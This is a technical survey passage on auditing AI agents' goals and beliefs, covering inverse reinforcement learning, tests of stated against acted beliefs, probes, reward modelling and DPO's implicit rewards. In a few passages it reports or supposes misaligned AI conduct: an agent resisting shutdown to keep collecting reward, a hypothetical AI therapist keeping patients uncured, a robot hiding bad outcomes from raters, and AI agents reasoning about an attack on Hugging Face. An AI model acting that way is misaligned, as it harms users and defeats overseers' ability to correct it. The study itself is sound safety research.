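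Under this rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference between the two Q values. Agents A, B and C each choose x about 95% of the time, so the auditor learns only that this difference is log(0.953/0.047) ≈ 3 for each agent. In the bus engine problem, the auditor gets two numbers from the policy, one for each mileage, but the unknowns are four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor.

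Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, which they can estimate from data. This assumption works badly for an audit because the auditor is partly trying to find out whether the agent's beliefs are true. If the true probabilities of reaching the good state are 0.8 with x and 0.2 with y, an auditor who assumes rational expectations will mistake agent B's false belief for a preference, concluding that B assigns a utility of −3 to choosing x and 0 to choosing y, apart from the state it reaches.

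An auditor who knows the reward can instead infer the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which researchers inferred professional tennis servers' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning a game. Servers presumably want to win, so the researchers could set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They also had to restrict the form of the beliefs.

This is harder with a trained AI system, even though its developers know the reward they used. Levine notes that an agent trained on one reward often pursues something else once deployed, especially in conditions unlike its training.

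An auditor who knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the reward for one action in each state has just enough information to recover all the other rewards. A study of people who read serial fiction online assumed that the option to stop reading was worth 0. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong one fits the data perfectly. Suppose an auditor knows agent B's beliefs and the value of the end states, but wrongly assumes that the reward for action y is 0. The auditor must then conclude that B's reward for action x is 3. If a third action has the same odds as x and B is neutral about it, the auditor will predict that B strongly prefers x to the third action, although B is indifferent between them.

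One can construct a reward that fits any policy, without analyzing the policy, by taking the logarithm of its choice probabilities, but this reward describes an agent that likes doing whatever it does.

None of this matters much if the aim is only to predict choices in familiar conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The model could still recommend good routes even if its fitted reward were wrong in all the ways above, as long as roads and drivers' beliefs about them stayed much the same.

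### Changing what the actions do

The three agents come apart when the probabilities change and they know it:

| What the agents learn | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions reach the good state with probability 0.5 | y | x | x |
| x reaches it with probability 0.2 and y with 0.8 | y | y | x |

An auditor who can measure differences in Q can also recover the agents' goals and part of their beliefs. Let D be the reward for x minus the reward for y, and G the value of the good state. When both probabilities are 0.5, the difference in Q is D. When they are 0.2 for x and 0.8 for y, it is D − 0.6G. For agent A the two measurements are −3 and −9, so D is −3 and G is 10. A's original difference was 3, which must equal D plus G times the gap between the two probabilities A first believed. Solving 3 = −3 + 10 × gap gives a gap of 0.6. The same steps give a gap of 0 for agent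 B. The auditor can recover only the gap between the original probabilities, so for A it learns that they differ by 0.6 but not that they are 0.8 and 0.2.

The method fails to find C's beliefs, because G is 0 and C's choices don't depend on where the actions lead. For the same reason, the devastated husband's opinion of his wife's chances couldn't be inferred from his bets.

Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments are enough to identify the reward, apart from a constant, if their transition probabilities differ enough. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their algorithm first tries each available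 environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment whose demonstrations should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. After n rounds, the loss from acting on the estimated reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

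These results assume that the expert's beliefs are correct. The expert follows the best policy for whatever environment it is in, apart from a known amount of randomness, and the guarantees weaken in proportion to any shortfall. Suppose nobody tells agent B about the changes, so it still gives both actions a probability of 0.5. The difference in Q is then 3 in every environment. An auditor who assumes that B knows the true probabilities will infer that G is 0, and so that B doesn't care about reaching the good state, when in fact B values it at 10.

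If nobody can change the environment, the auditor can still work out how much the ambiguity matters. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes considering every reward that fits the data and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose someone must act on an agent's behalf after the probabilities have switched to 0.2 and 0.8, and knows only that its reward is A's or C's. Taking x would lose 9 if the reward is A's, and taking y would lose 3 if it is C's. Taking x a quarter of the time limits the expected loss to 2.25 in either case. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given use. If the probabilities had not changed, the uninformativeness would have been 0, because x is best under both rewards.

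### When the goal is known

Suppose an auditor knows agent A's reward and offers A a third action, with no penalty, that reaches the good state with a stated probability q. A switches from x to the new action when q passes 0.5. At that point the two actions have equal expected reward, so −3 + 10p = 10 × 0.5, where p is A's probability that x works, and p is 0.8. Agent B also switches at 0.5. The auditor would correctly infer that B's probability is 0.5 by using B's reward, but would infer 0.8 by using A's.

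A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine explains, extends this trick to whole world models. It assumes that the agent's decision affects its utility but not the rest of the environment. The auditor knows the utility and can intervene, for example by fixing the value of a variable or hiding one of the agent's observations. The auditor tells the agent about each intervention. If the agent does nearly as well as possible under every such intervention, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. For a perfect agent, the model is exact in almost all cases. Richens and Everitt proved a second theorem with David Abel, for agents that can pursue many goals with several steps. For goals of n steps, the error in each recovered transition probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails.

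The theorems are strong evidence that a very capable agent must have something equivalent to a world model, but they are less useful for finding mistakes in that model. Richens and Everitt's guarantee covers agents that do well in the real environment, so the model recovered from such an agent has to be close to the truth. A drone whose map mislabels a highway does badly in the real environment, so the guarantee is weaker for it. The theorem also assumes unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy. Levine lists the number of samples an auditor would need as an open problem.

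Everitt and Richens have also shown how little an auditor can learn without interventions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether an auditor who sees an agent's utility and decisions can predict its choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent is "grounded", which means that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the auditor observes it.

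In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Two-fifths of patients have good blood pressure. All of these do well on treatment 1, but only half do well on treatment 0. Now suppose the system is to treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The records can't show how the other three-fifths would respond, so anywhere from none to all of them might do well:

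| | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The system may therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8, or worse by as much as 0.4. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on every observation but differ on which treatment is better, so the auditor can't rule out either choice.

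The auditor can predict more about the system's choices when conditions are more familiar. If the success rates stayed the same but more than two-thirds of patients already had good blood pressure, the lowest rate for treatment 1 would exceed the highest for treatment 0. The auditor could then be sure that the system wouldn't choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an auditor can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

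### How much data an audit needs

Even when an agent's choices determine its beliefs and utilities in principle, an auditor may never see enough choices to infer them. For example, to measure agent A's Q difference of −9 by counting choices, the auditor must wait for an action that A takes about once in 8,000 times.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studied the problem with simulated agents that chose between options with three possible consequences. Helzner fixed the utility of the worst consequence at 0 and the best at 1 in every situation, so only the utility of the middle one had to be found. The probabilities an agent assigned to an option's consequences depended on the option's features. A sensitivity parameter set how reliably the agent chose the option with the highest expected utility.

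A statistical model recovered the sensitivity well, with 90% intervals that contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulated runs. But the choices barely reduced the model's uncertainty about the agent's beliefs or utilities, because different combinations of the two can give an option the same value. For example, an option worth 0.5 might offer an even chance of the best and worst consequences, or a guaranteed middle consequence that the agent rates at 0.5.

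Helzner then added gambles with stated probabilities. The agent's beliefs don't affect its choices among these, so the choices identify its utilities if the gambles are varied enough. This is the same idea as telling agents A, B and C what their actions do. In 100 simulated data sets, Helzner compared 50 ordinary choices with a mix of 25 ordinary choices and 25 gambles. The gambles narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8%, and the average error didn't detectably change.

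This result partly reflects the particular gambles used, which Helzner hadn't chosen to be informative. An agent's choice between the middle consequence for certain and a fifty-fifty gamble on the other two would show directly whether the middle one's utility is above or below a half, and Helzner suggests trying such designs next. But the result is a fair warning to an auditor who plans to ask an agent a few dozen miscellaneous questions.

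Helzner also applied the method to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model did two tasks. In one it chose which of several insurance claims to investigate, and in the other it chose which of several urn gambles to take. The claims and the gambles each came from a pool of 30. Helzner collected about 300 choices at each of five settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The data supported a systematic effect of temperature on sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task, and were inconclusive in the other two.

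These experiments couldn't have revealed what the models believed. The beliefs had 64 free parameters in the insurance task and 96 in the urn task, while 30 options provide at most 29 independent comparisons of expected utility. More choices among the same options wouldn't raise that limit. An auditor can use Helzner's method to measure how consistently a model maximises something, but not to identify its beliefs or goals.

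### Asking the agent

An auditor could ask a language model for a probability, treat the answer as the model's belief, and infer its utilities from its choices. But the answer may have nothing to do with how the model makes those choices.

Yamin and colleagues test whether a stated belief could be the one a model acts on. Their only assumption about the model's goals is that its utility depends only on the action and the patient's true condition. If utility could also depend on how the case is described, any behaviour would fit the stated belief, because the model could prefer whatever action it took in each case. The researchers give the model a case and ask how likely the diagnosis is. In a separate conversation, they give it the same case and ask it to act. Only the researchers know the true diagnosis.

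One test is whether the action carries information about the diagnosis that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model says 30% for each of 200 patients, then treats 100 of them:

| | Patients | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 45 |
| Not treated | 100 | 15 |

The model's stated probability of 30% is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the frequency of illness, since 60 of the 200 patients are ill. But if the model had treated all 200 as equally likely to be ill, it couldn't have picked out the ones who were, so it must have used information that the 30% doesn't express. Yamin and colleagues measure this missing information by how much knowing the model's action improves a prediction of the diagnosis. Here it reduces the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.19, or by 11%.

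A model can also be miscalibrated and still pass this test. If it reports a 30% chance of illness for a group of patients, 60% of whom are ill, and its choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who is ill, the 30% may be its actual but mistaken belief.

A model that acted and answered at random would also pass, so the other test checks whether actions follow beliefs. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. The researchers don't need to know how much more, because they search for any set of values that would make the pattern hold. A model passes both tests if and only if some near-rational agent could hold the stated beliefs and act as the model does. "Near-rational" here covers agents that choose with some randomness or are reluctant to depart from a default policy.

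Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to several families of language models in four medical settings. The models' actions revealed information about the diagnosis that their stated beliefs left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models, which behave much like agents whose stated beliefs are their actual beliefs.

A model that passes both tests could still believe something other than what it states. When there are only two possible conditions, ill or healthy, the second test uses only the order of the stated probabilities, and relabelling them doesn't affect the first. A model that always stated half the probability it believed could therefore pass both. Suppose such a model treats patients when it believes the probability of illness is above 30%, so its stated threshold is 15%. An auditor who trusts the 15% will infer that the model considers an untreated illness 5.7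 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the true figure is 2.3.

A calibration check would expose the halving if the model's real beliefs were accurate, because about 30% of the patients it rated at 15% would be ill. But an honest model that underestimated illness by half would produce the same records. Observed frequencies can therefore show whether a reported probability is accurate, but they show whether the agent believes it only if there is some reason to think the agent's beliefs are accurate.

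### Looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a neural network's internal activity. Yamin and colleagues cite work in which probes distinguished true statements from false ones. A probe could therefore find information that a model uses but doesn't state, as with the 200 patients.

However, the researcher has to train the probe on examples labelled true or false, and Yamin and colleagues point out that these labels bring in outside information. The probe may therefore find something other than the model's own belief. It might also detect a fact that is present in the network but plays no part in its decisions. To check, a researcher could change the relevant activity and see whether the choices change as they should. For example, if agent A's 0.8 became 0.5, its value for x would fall from 5 to 2, equal to its value for y.

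The agent may also have no separate beliefs and goals to find. If a Q-learner had learned the values 5 and 2 from experience, even a perfect probe would recover only those numbers, and the auditor still couldn't separate beliefs from goals.

The text in which a language model reasons before it acts is another source of evidence about its beliefs and goals. Levine reports that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied on transcripts of AI agents reasoning about how to carry it out. But new models are increasingly able to reason without writing such text.

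### Preferences stored as priors

Active inference agents that represent preferences and beliefs as two separate distributions are comparatively easy to audit, because the auditor can read each from its own table. An auditor who can't tell which table is which can change an entry in one of them. If that table holds the preferences, the agent's plans should change but its forecasts should not.

Reading the table is much safer than inferring it from choices. On average, the camera agent's preferences favour a blank screen over seeing the valve by 0.35. It still switches on the clear camera because it values information, and the information gain of 0.69 outweighs those preferences, giving the clear camera an advantage of 0.35 in expected free energy. An auditor who assumed the agent was an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would wrongly conclude that, on average, it prefers seeing the valve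 by 0.35. Offering the blurred camera would reveal the mistake, since the agent leaves that one off.

The one-distribution design doesn't store beliefs and preferences in separate tables. The stored 1/7 for a drip and 2/7 for a dry pipe each combine the two, and an auditor can separate them only by learning one from another source. Inspecting real valves isn't enough, because the agent's beliefs about them may be wrong. If half of the valves leak but the agent believes that a third do, an auditor who divides the stored numbers by the true frequencies will report a dislike of drips that the agent doesn't have.

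The auditor could instead give the agent a belief. Suppose the agent learns from experience, and the auditor shows it thousands of valves, half of which leak. Its probability that the next valve leaks should end up near 1/2, whatever it was at first. If the stored ratio of drip to dry pipe is still 1 to 2 afterwards, the agent prefers a dry pipe by 2 to 1 and must have started with even odds on a leak. If the ratio has moved to 1 to 1, the agent has no preference between them, and its original odds on a leak were 1 to 2. A single gauge reading wouldn't distinguish these two agents, because it would multiply both their ratios by the same factor.

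This works only if the agent's preferences don't change as leaks become more or less familiar. It would mislead an auditor about the agents Sajid and colleagues describe, which come to prefer whatever they see most often.

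## Reward modelling when beliefs and preferences are mixed

Developers often can't write down the reward function they want, so they estimate one from people's judgements. This is called reward modelling, and it can go wrong because people judge partly by what they expect to happen, not only by what they want. Fine-tuning creates a similar mixture in the trained agent by combining the estimated reward with the agent's existing tendencies, so recovering the reward from the agent requires separating the two.

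### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure for language models. The developers first train a model on examples of good answers. They then use it to write pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer they prefer. A popular way to interpret the replies is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

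p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

If people prefer the first answer 75% of the time, its reward is higher by log 3 = 1.10. The developers train a neural network to output the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

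For robots and games, people usually compare short clips of behaviour instead of answers. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the assumption that a person scores each clip by adding up the rewards of the steps it shows. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the two scores into the probability that the person chooses each clip.

### Judging an unfinished trajectory

A clip usually stops before the task is finished, and the person watching has some idea of what would come next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot looking for treasure. In a simple version, the robot starts in cell 2 of a seven-cell corridor, and the treasure is in cell 7. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, to cell 1. Clip B shows it taking two steps right, to cell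 4.

The rewards add up to −1 in clip A and −2 in clip B. But someone who knows that the corridor ends in a wall will probably prefer clip B, which brings the robot closer to the treasure. Someone with the same goal who wrongly believes that the corridor wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer clip A.

Marklund and Van Roy compare three models of how people score clips. In the formulas, V and Q are the values the person expects, given their own beliefs.

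| Score | Formula | Solid wall: A | Solid wall: B | Wraps around: A | Wraps around: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Σ r | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Advantage | Σ (Q − V) | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r + V(last state) | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The advantage of a step is its expected return minus that of the best available step, so the best step has an advantage of 0. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed this model in terms of regret, which is the advantage with the sign reversed. The bootstrapped return is the reward in the clip plus the reward the person expects afterwards.

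The last two models predict the same choices here, because both clips start in the same cell. The person who believes in the solid wall prefers B by 2 points and chooses it 88% of the time. The other person prefers A by 3 points and chooses it 95% of the time. The models differ in what a learner would conclude about the second person's goals:

- A learner that assumes summed reward has to conclude that moving left is good in itself, because it has nowhere else to put the 3 points.
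- A learner that assumes advantage, and knows that the wall is solid, will take it for granted that the person knows this too. It can then explain the choice only by a large reward at the left end.
- A learner that assumes the bootstrapped return can give cell 1 a high value without giving it a high reward.

The third learner can separate reward from value by comparing clips that end in the same cell. Suppose one clip goes straight from cell 3 to cell 4 and another makes the same trip in three steps by way of cell 2. The value of cell 4 cancels, and both people prefer the direct route by 2 points, which shows that each step has a reward of −1. The learner can then work out from clips A and B that the second person assigns cell 1 a value 2 points higher than cell 4's, whereas the first assigns it a value 3 points lower.

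The clips also need to start in different places. If they all started in cell 2, the learner could replace each reward with the step's advantage, set every value to 0, and fit the choices equally well. This is the reward shaping that turned agent A's rewards into agent C's.

### What the bootstrapped return can recover

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function fits the person's preferences among complete futures, including gambles between them. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must imagine every future with the same policy and transition probabilities, and where a clip ends must not affect how often they expect to be in each state in the long run.

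Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V fits all the person's choices between clips, and the r in any such pair correctly expresses what the person wants. This holds even if the policy and probabilities the person imagines are wrong. For example, a chess player may nearly always choose clips in which the opponent loses a queen. A learner could attribute this to the value of the position and still conclude that the player cares only about winning.

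This is a stronger result than an auditor can get from actions alone, because a clip also shows what happened after each action. Marklund and Van Roy compare their approach to Savage's because both explain choices by goals and beliefs together. They also assume, as Savage had to, that rewards in different states are on one scale and can be added.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, and the other thought the grid wrapped around and so believed every corner was close to the goal. Each chose between random clips of three states. To make the problem harder, Marklund and Van Roy removed all pairs of clips that ended in the same state. The learner recovered the same reward function from both people, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the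 typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the value differences two, four or eight times as large slowed learning considerably, while using only pairs of clips that ended in the same state sped it up.

The next table shows whether a learner with unlimited data recovers a reward that matches the person's goals. In the two advantage rows, the learner knows the true transition probabilities.

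| How the person chooses | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The third row shows a limit. Someone who judges each step against what they think is best, and wrongly thinks the corridor wraps around, gives a perfect score to a step left from cell 1. Because their mistake affects the score for the step rather than for the final state, the learner records it as reward, and the robot repeatedly walks into the wall.

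Simulated people can't show how often real people choose in each of these ways. Marklund and Van Roy point to one piece of evidence from Christiano's experiments, where rewards fitted with the summed-reward model included rewards that people were only anticipating. Their own model also assumes that the person can see everything that matters in the clip, so a robot that can hide a bad outcome may learn to do so.

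Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's reward function and how they turn goals into actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming a choice model by training a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using tasks whose rewards are known. The network came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour. But the method assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when their goals are unknown as in the training tasks.

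### Treating means as ends

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. They construct a small example in which confusing the two motives does severe harm.

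The example has three states. In the waiting state, the agent gets a reward of 0. Each attempt to move on has a small probability of taking it to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay, or move to the goal state for a large reward and then return to waiting. Suppose the goal reward is 20 and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with probability 1/15. The best policy is always to try to move on. A cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step.

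Now suppose the designer's estimate of the reward is 85% true reward and 15% value. A state's value is the future reward a person expects from it, compared with the waiting state.

| State | True reward | Value | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 16.8 | 1.66 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The estimate looks reasonable because the goal still has by far the highest reward, but it gives an agent only 1.26 per step for completing the cycle and 1.66 for staying in the instrumental state. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any share of value above about 13% is enough to cause this. If the goal is worth 100 and the probability of moving on is 0.01, about 2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the share is, it leads to the worst result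 in some versions of the example.

Reward shaping also rewards an agent for making progress, but it does not cause this damage, because it adds reward once, when the agent enters a better state, and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The mistaken estimate adds the state's value to the reward again at every step.

The usual way of fitting a reward can produce this mistake. Suppose people compare one-step clips that start from the same state, and judge them by the bootstrapped return. The clips differ only in the state they lead to, so the choice depends only on the values of those two states. A learner that assumes people judge by summed reward will treat these values as rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data its estimate equals the value function, apart from a constant. In the three-state example, the learner would give the instrumental state a reward of 16.8. With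 longer clips, the estimate is a mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when an agent can only rarely visit high-reward states but can stay in a low-reward state that leads to them. Their clearest real example comes from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on learned rewards in Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, and one agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

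The other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from transcripts that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It could then keep helping the patient resist for a minute at a time without curing them, since a cured patient would stop coming. If a person wanted an agent to shut down, and the agent got reward for each step towards shutting down, it could get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

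### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Reward models for language models usually score complete answers, but raters may judge an answer by the consequences they expect it to have. Suppose the raters wrongly believe that antibiotics cure colds. They will prefer answers that recommend antibiotics, and the fitted reward will be higher for those answers even though the raters only want patients to get better.

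The developers then fine-tune the language model to earn this reward. If they simply maximised it, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer to a prompt every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and note that it would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. Developers therefore penalise the policy π for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They maximise

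E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation is over answers y from π, and β sets the price of moving away. For a given prompt, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting π_ref(y) = Z π*(y) exp(−r(y)/β) into the KL penalty cancels the expected reward, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π* itself.

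This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and the fine-tuned policy as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues derive the same result from an optimality variable. Conditioning on success can make a risky action look good by inferring good luck, but this doesn't happen for a single answer, because the model chooses every word. It could happen for a model that uses tools, if someone conditioned on success without holding the tools' behaviour fixed.

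Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian view separates choosing the target distribution from getting the model to approximate it. For example, a developer who wants no swearing can give a likelihood of 1 to text without swear words and 0 to all other text. The posterior then excludes text with swear words and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The developer can approximate this posterior by fine-tuning the model, or leave the model alone and discard any answer that contains a swear word. Korbak and colleagues accept that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain some regularities in training and gives little guidance on practical choices such as training settings.

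The posterior is a distribution over what the model writes, and its probabilities needn't match the model's confidence in any claim. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers.

### Recovering the implicit reward

The formula for π* also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

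r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Any fine-tuned model therefore defines an implicit reward, β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], which measures how much more likely an answer is under the fine-tuned model than under the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues used this to simplify training. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model itself until it predicts people's choices. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual procedure at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO still includes the KL penalty,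 because its loss contains the reference model.

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question. The first repeats a common misconception, and the second corrects it. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and fine-tuning with β = 1 changes both to 0.5.

| | Misconception | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tuned probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
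| Implicit reward | log(0.5/0.8) = −0.470 | log(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 |

The correction has gained 0.916 + 0.470 = 1.386, or log 4, in reward over the misconception. We can check this by multiplying the correction's reference probability of 0.2 by 4, which makes the two answers equally likely.

An auditor who has only the tuned model sees two answers with equal probability. If the auditor assumes that the reference model also gave them equal probability, the implicit reward is 0 for both, and fine-tuning seems to have had no effect on this question. If the auditor assumes reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the correction seems to have lost 1.386 in implicit reward relative to the other answer. This is another compensating change, in which the reference model and the reward vary together without changing the agent's behaviour.

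The auditor also needs to know β. If β was 0.1 instead of 1, the same probabilities imply a reward difference of only 0.139. The formula recovers the reward used in training only if training reached the optimum. If the developers had stopped when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the auditor would calculate a difference of 0.98 instead of 1.386.

### Preferences inside the reference model

The implicit reward covers only changes made after the reference model. The 0.8 might reflect how often people repeat the misconception in the training text. But the same reference model would result if an earlier model gave each answer a probability of 0.5 and a first round of fine-tuning, also with β = 1, rewarded the misconception by 1.386 because the people who compared the answers believed it. The second round then added 1.386 for the correction. The two rewards cancel when measured from the original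 model, so the tuned model has no preference between the answers, but it prefers the correction by 1.386 when measured from the model in between. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that the developers rewarded the misconception and later reversed this.

A preference already in the reference model doesn't appear in the implicit reward. Some training methods put preferences there on purpose. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes pretraining a model on text labelled with scores for how well the text fits human preferences, and reports that using this feedback from the start tends to work better than adding it only in fine-tuning. If developers used such a model as the reference, the implicit reward would leave out everything the model had learned from those scores.

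### Learning a preference prior from experts

In active inference, the preference prior serves as a reward, and someone has to choose it. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) estimates it from an expert's behaviour. The paper trains a network to predict the expert's next observation from the current one and uses the prediction as the preference prior. The agent's reward for a step is the log probability of the new observation under this prior, plus a term for information gain.

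The prior changes with the agent's situation, which matters in Mountain Car, where the car has to back away from the goal to build up speed. The agent learned little with a fixed preference for the goal, but did much better with a prior learned from 5,000 pairs of expert observations. Shin and colleagues also tested the method on two other simple control tasks. The information term made no significant difference, and their method beat one standard algorithm for inferring rewards in both tasks where they compared the two. Copying the expert's actions worked about as well as their method in Mountain Car and better in balancing a pole. They also report that learning was unstable.

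An expert's observations depend on what the world allows as well as on what the expert wants. A reward learned from them can therefore still be ambiguous, although Shin and colleagues suggest that their approach avoids the usual ambiguity in inferring rewards. Suppose an expert wants to be in a valley, but strong winds let it get there only 70% of the time, and otherwise it lands on a hill. The learned reward for the valley is higher than for the hill by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. On a calm day the expert gets there 99% of the time, and the difference is log 99 = 4.6, although the expert wants the same thing. If an aimless traveller would also end up in the valley 70% of the time, the 70% is no evidence that the expert wants to be there.

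Using the log probability by itself assumes that all observations are equally likely for someone with no preferences. The auditor made the same mistake by assuming an even reference. Dividing by the aimless traveller's probabilities would correct for the wind, but not for the expert's false beliefs. An expert who wrongly thought the treasure corridor wrapped around would keep going left, so the learned prior would favour the left end.

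### How well implicit rewards generalise

An auditor with the right reference model might want to use the implicit reward to judge answers that people never compared. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which a network computes from its internal representation of the whole answer. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested how often each ranked the preferred answer higher.

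The implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit rewards when Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated the answers, and often on ordinary test data too. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, they were at least as accurate. Razin and colleagues say the weakness arises because an implicit reward depends heavily on the particular words in an answer. Training that raises the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. An auditor could therefore find that a tuned model's implicit reward is higher for one wording of a correction than for another and mistake this for a preference about the content.

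Another explanation was that a model with an implicit reward has to learn to write good answers, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are hard to find but easy to check. The model with the implicit reward picked out the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit reward model, even though it never produced a correct route itself.

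This is possible because the implicit reward is relative to the reference model. To give correct routes a reward 1.386 higher than incorrect ones with β = 1, fine-tuning needs to make them no more than four times as likely as before. If the reference model finds a correct route once in a billion attempts, the tuned model can find one four times in a billion and still rank every pair correctly. A high implicit reward for an answer therefore doesn't mean that the model is likely to give it.

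*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, also reports a low score for an implicit reward. A Llama model that its developers had tuned with DPO averaged 55.4, while the explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0. Both have about 8 billion parameters, but their training data and starting models differ, so this is weaker evidence about implicit rewards than the controlled comparison by Razin and colleagues.

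### When a reward model of the agent exists

If a tuned model and a reference model both give every answer some probability, the log ratio of their probabilities is a reward for which the tuned model is optimal under KL-penalised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues prove the converse, that for a given reference model this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. The exception is an answer that the reference model never gives, because fine-tuning can't make it possible and the data give no information about its reward.

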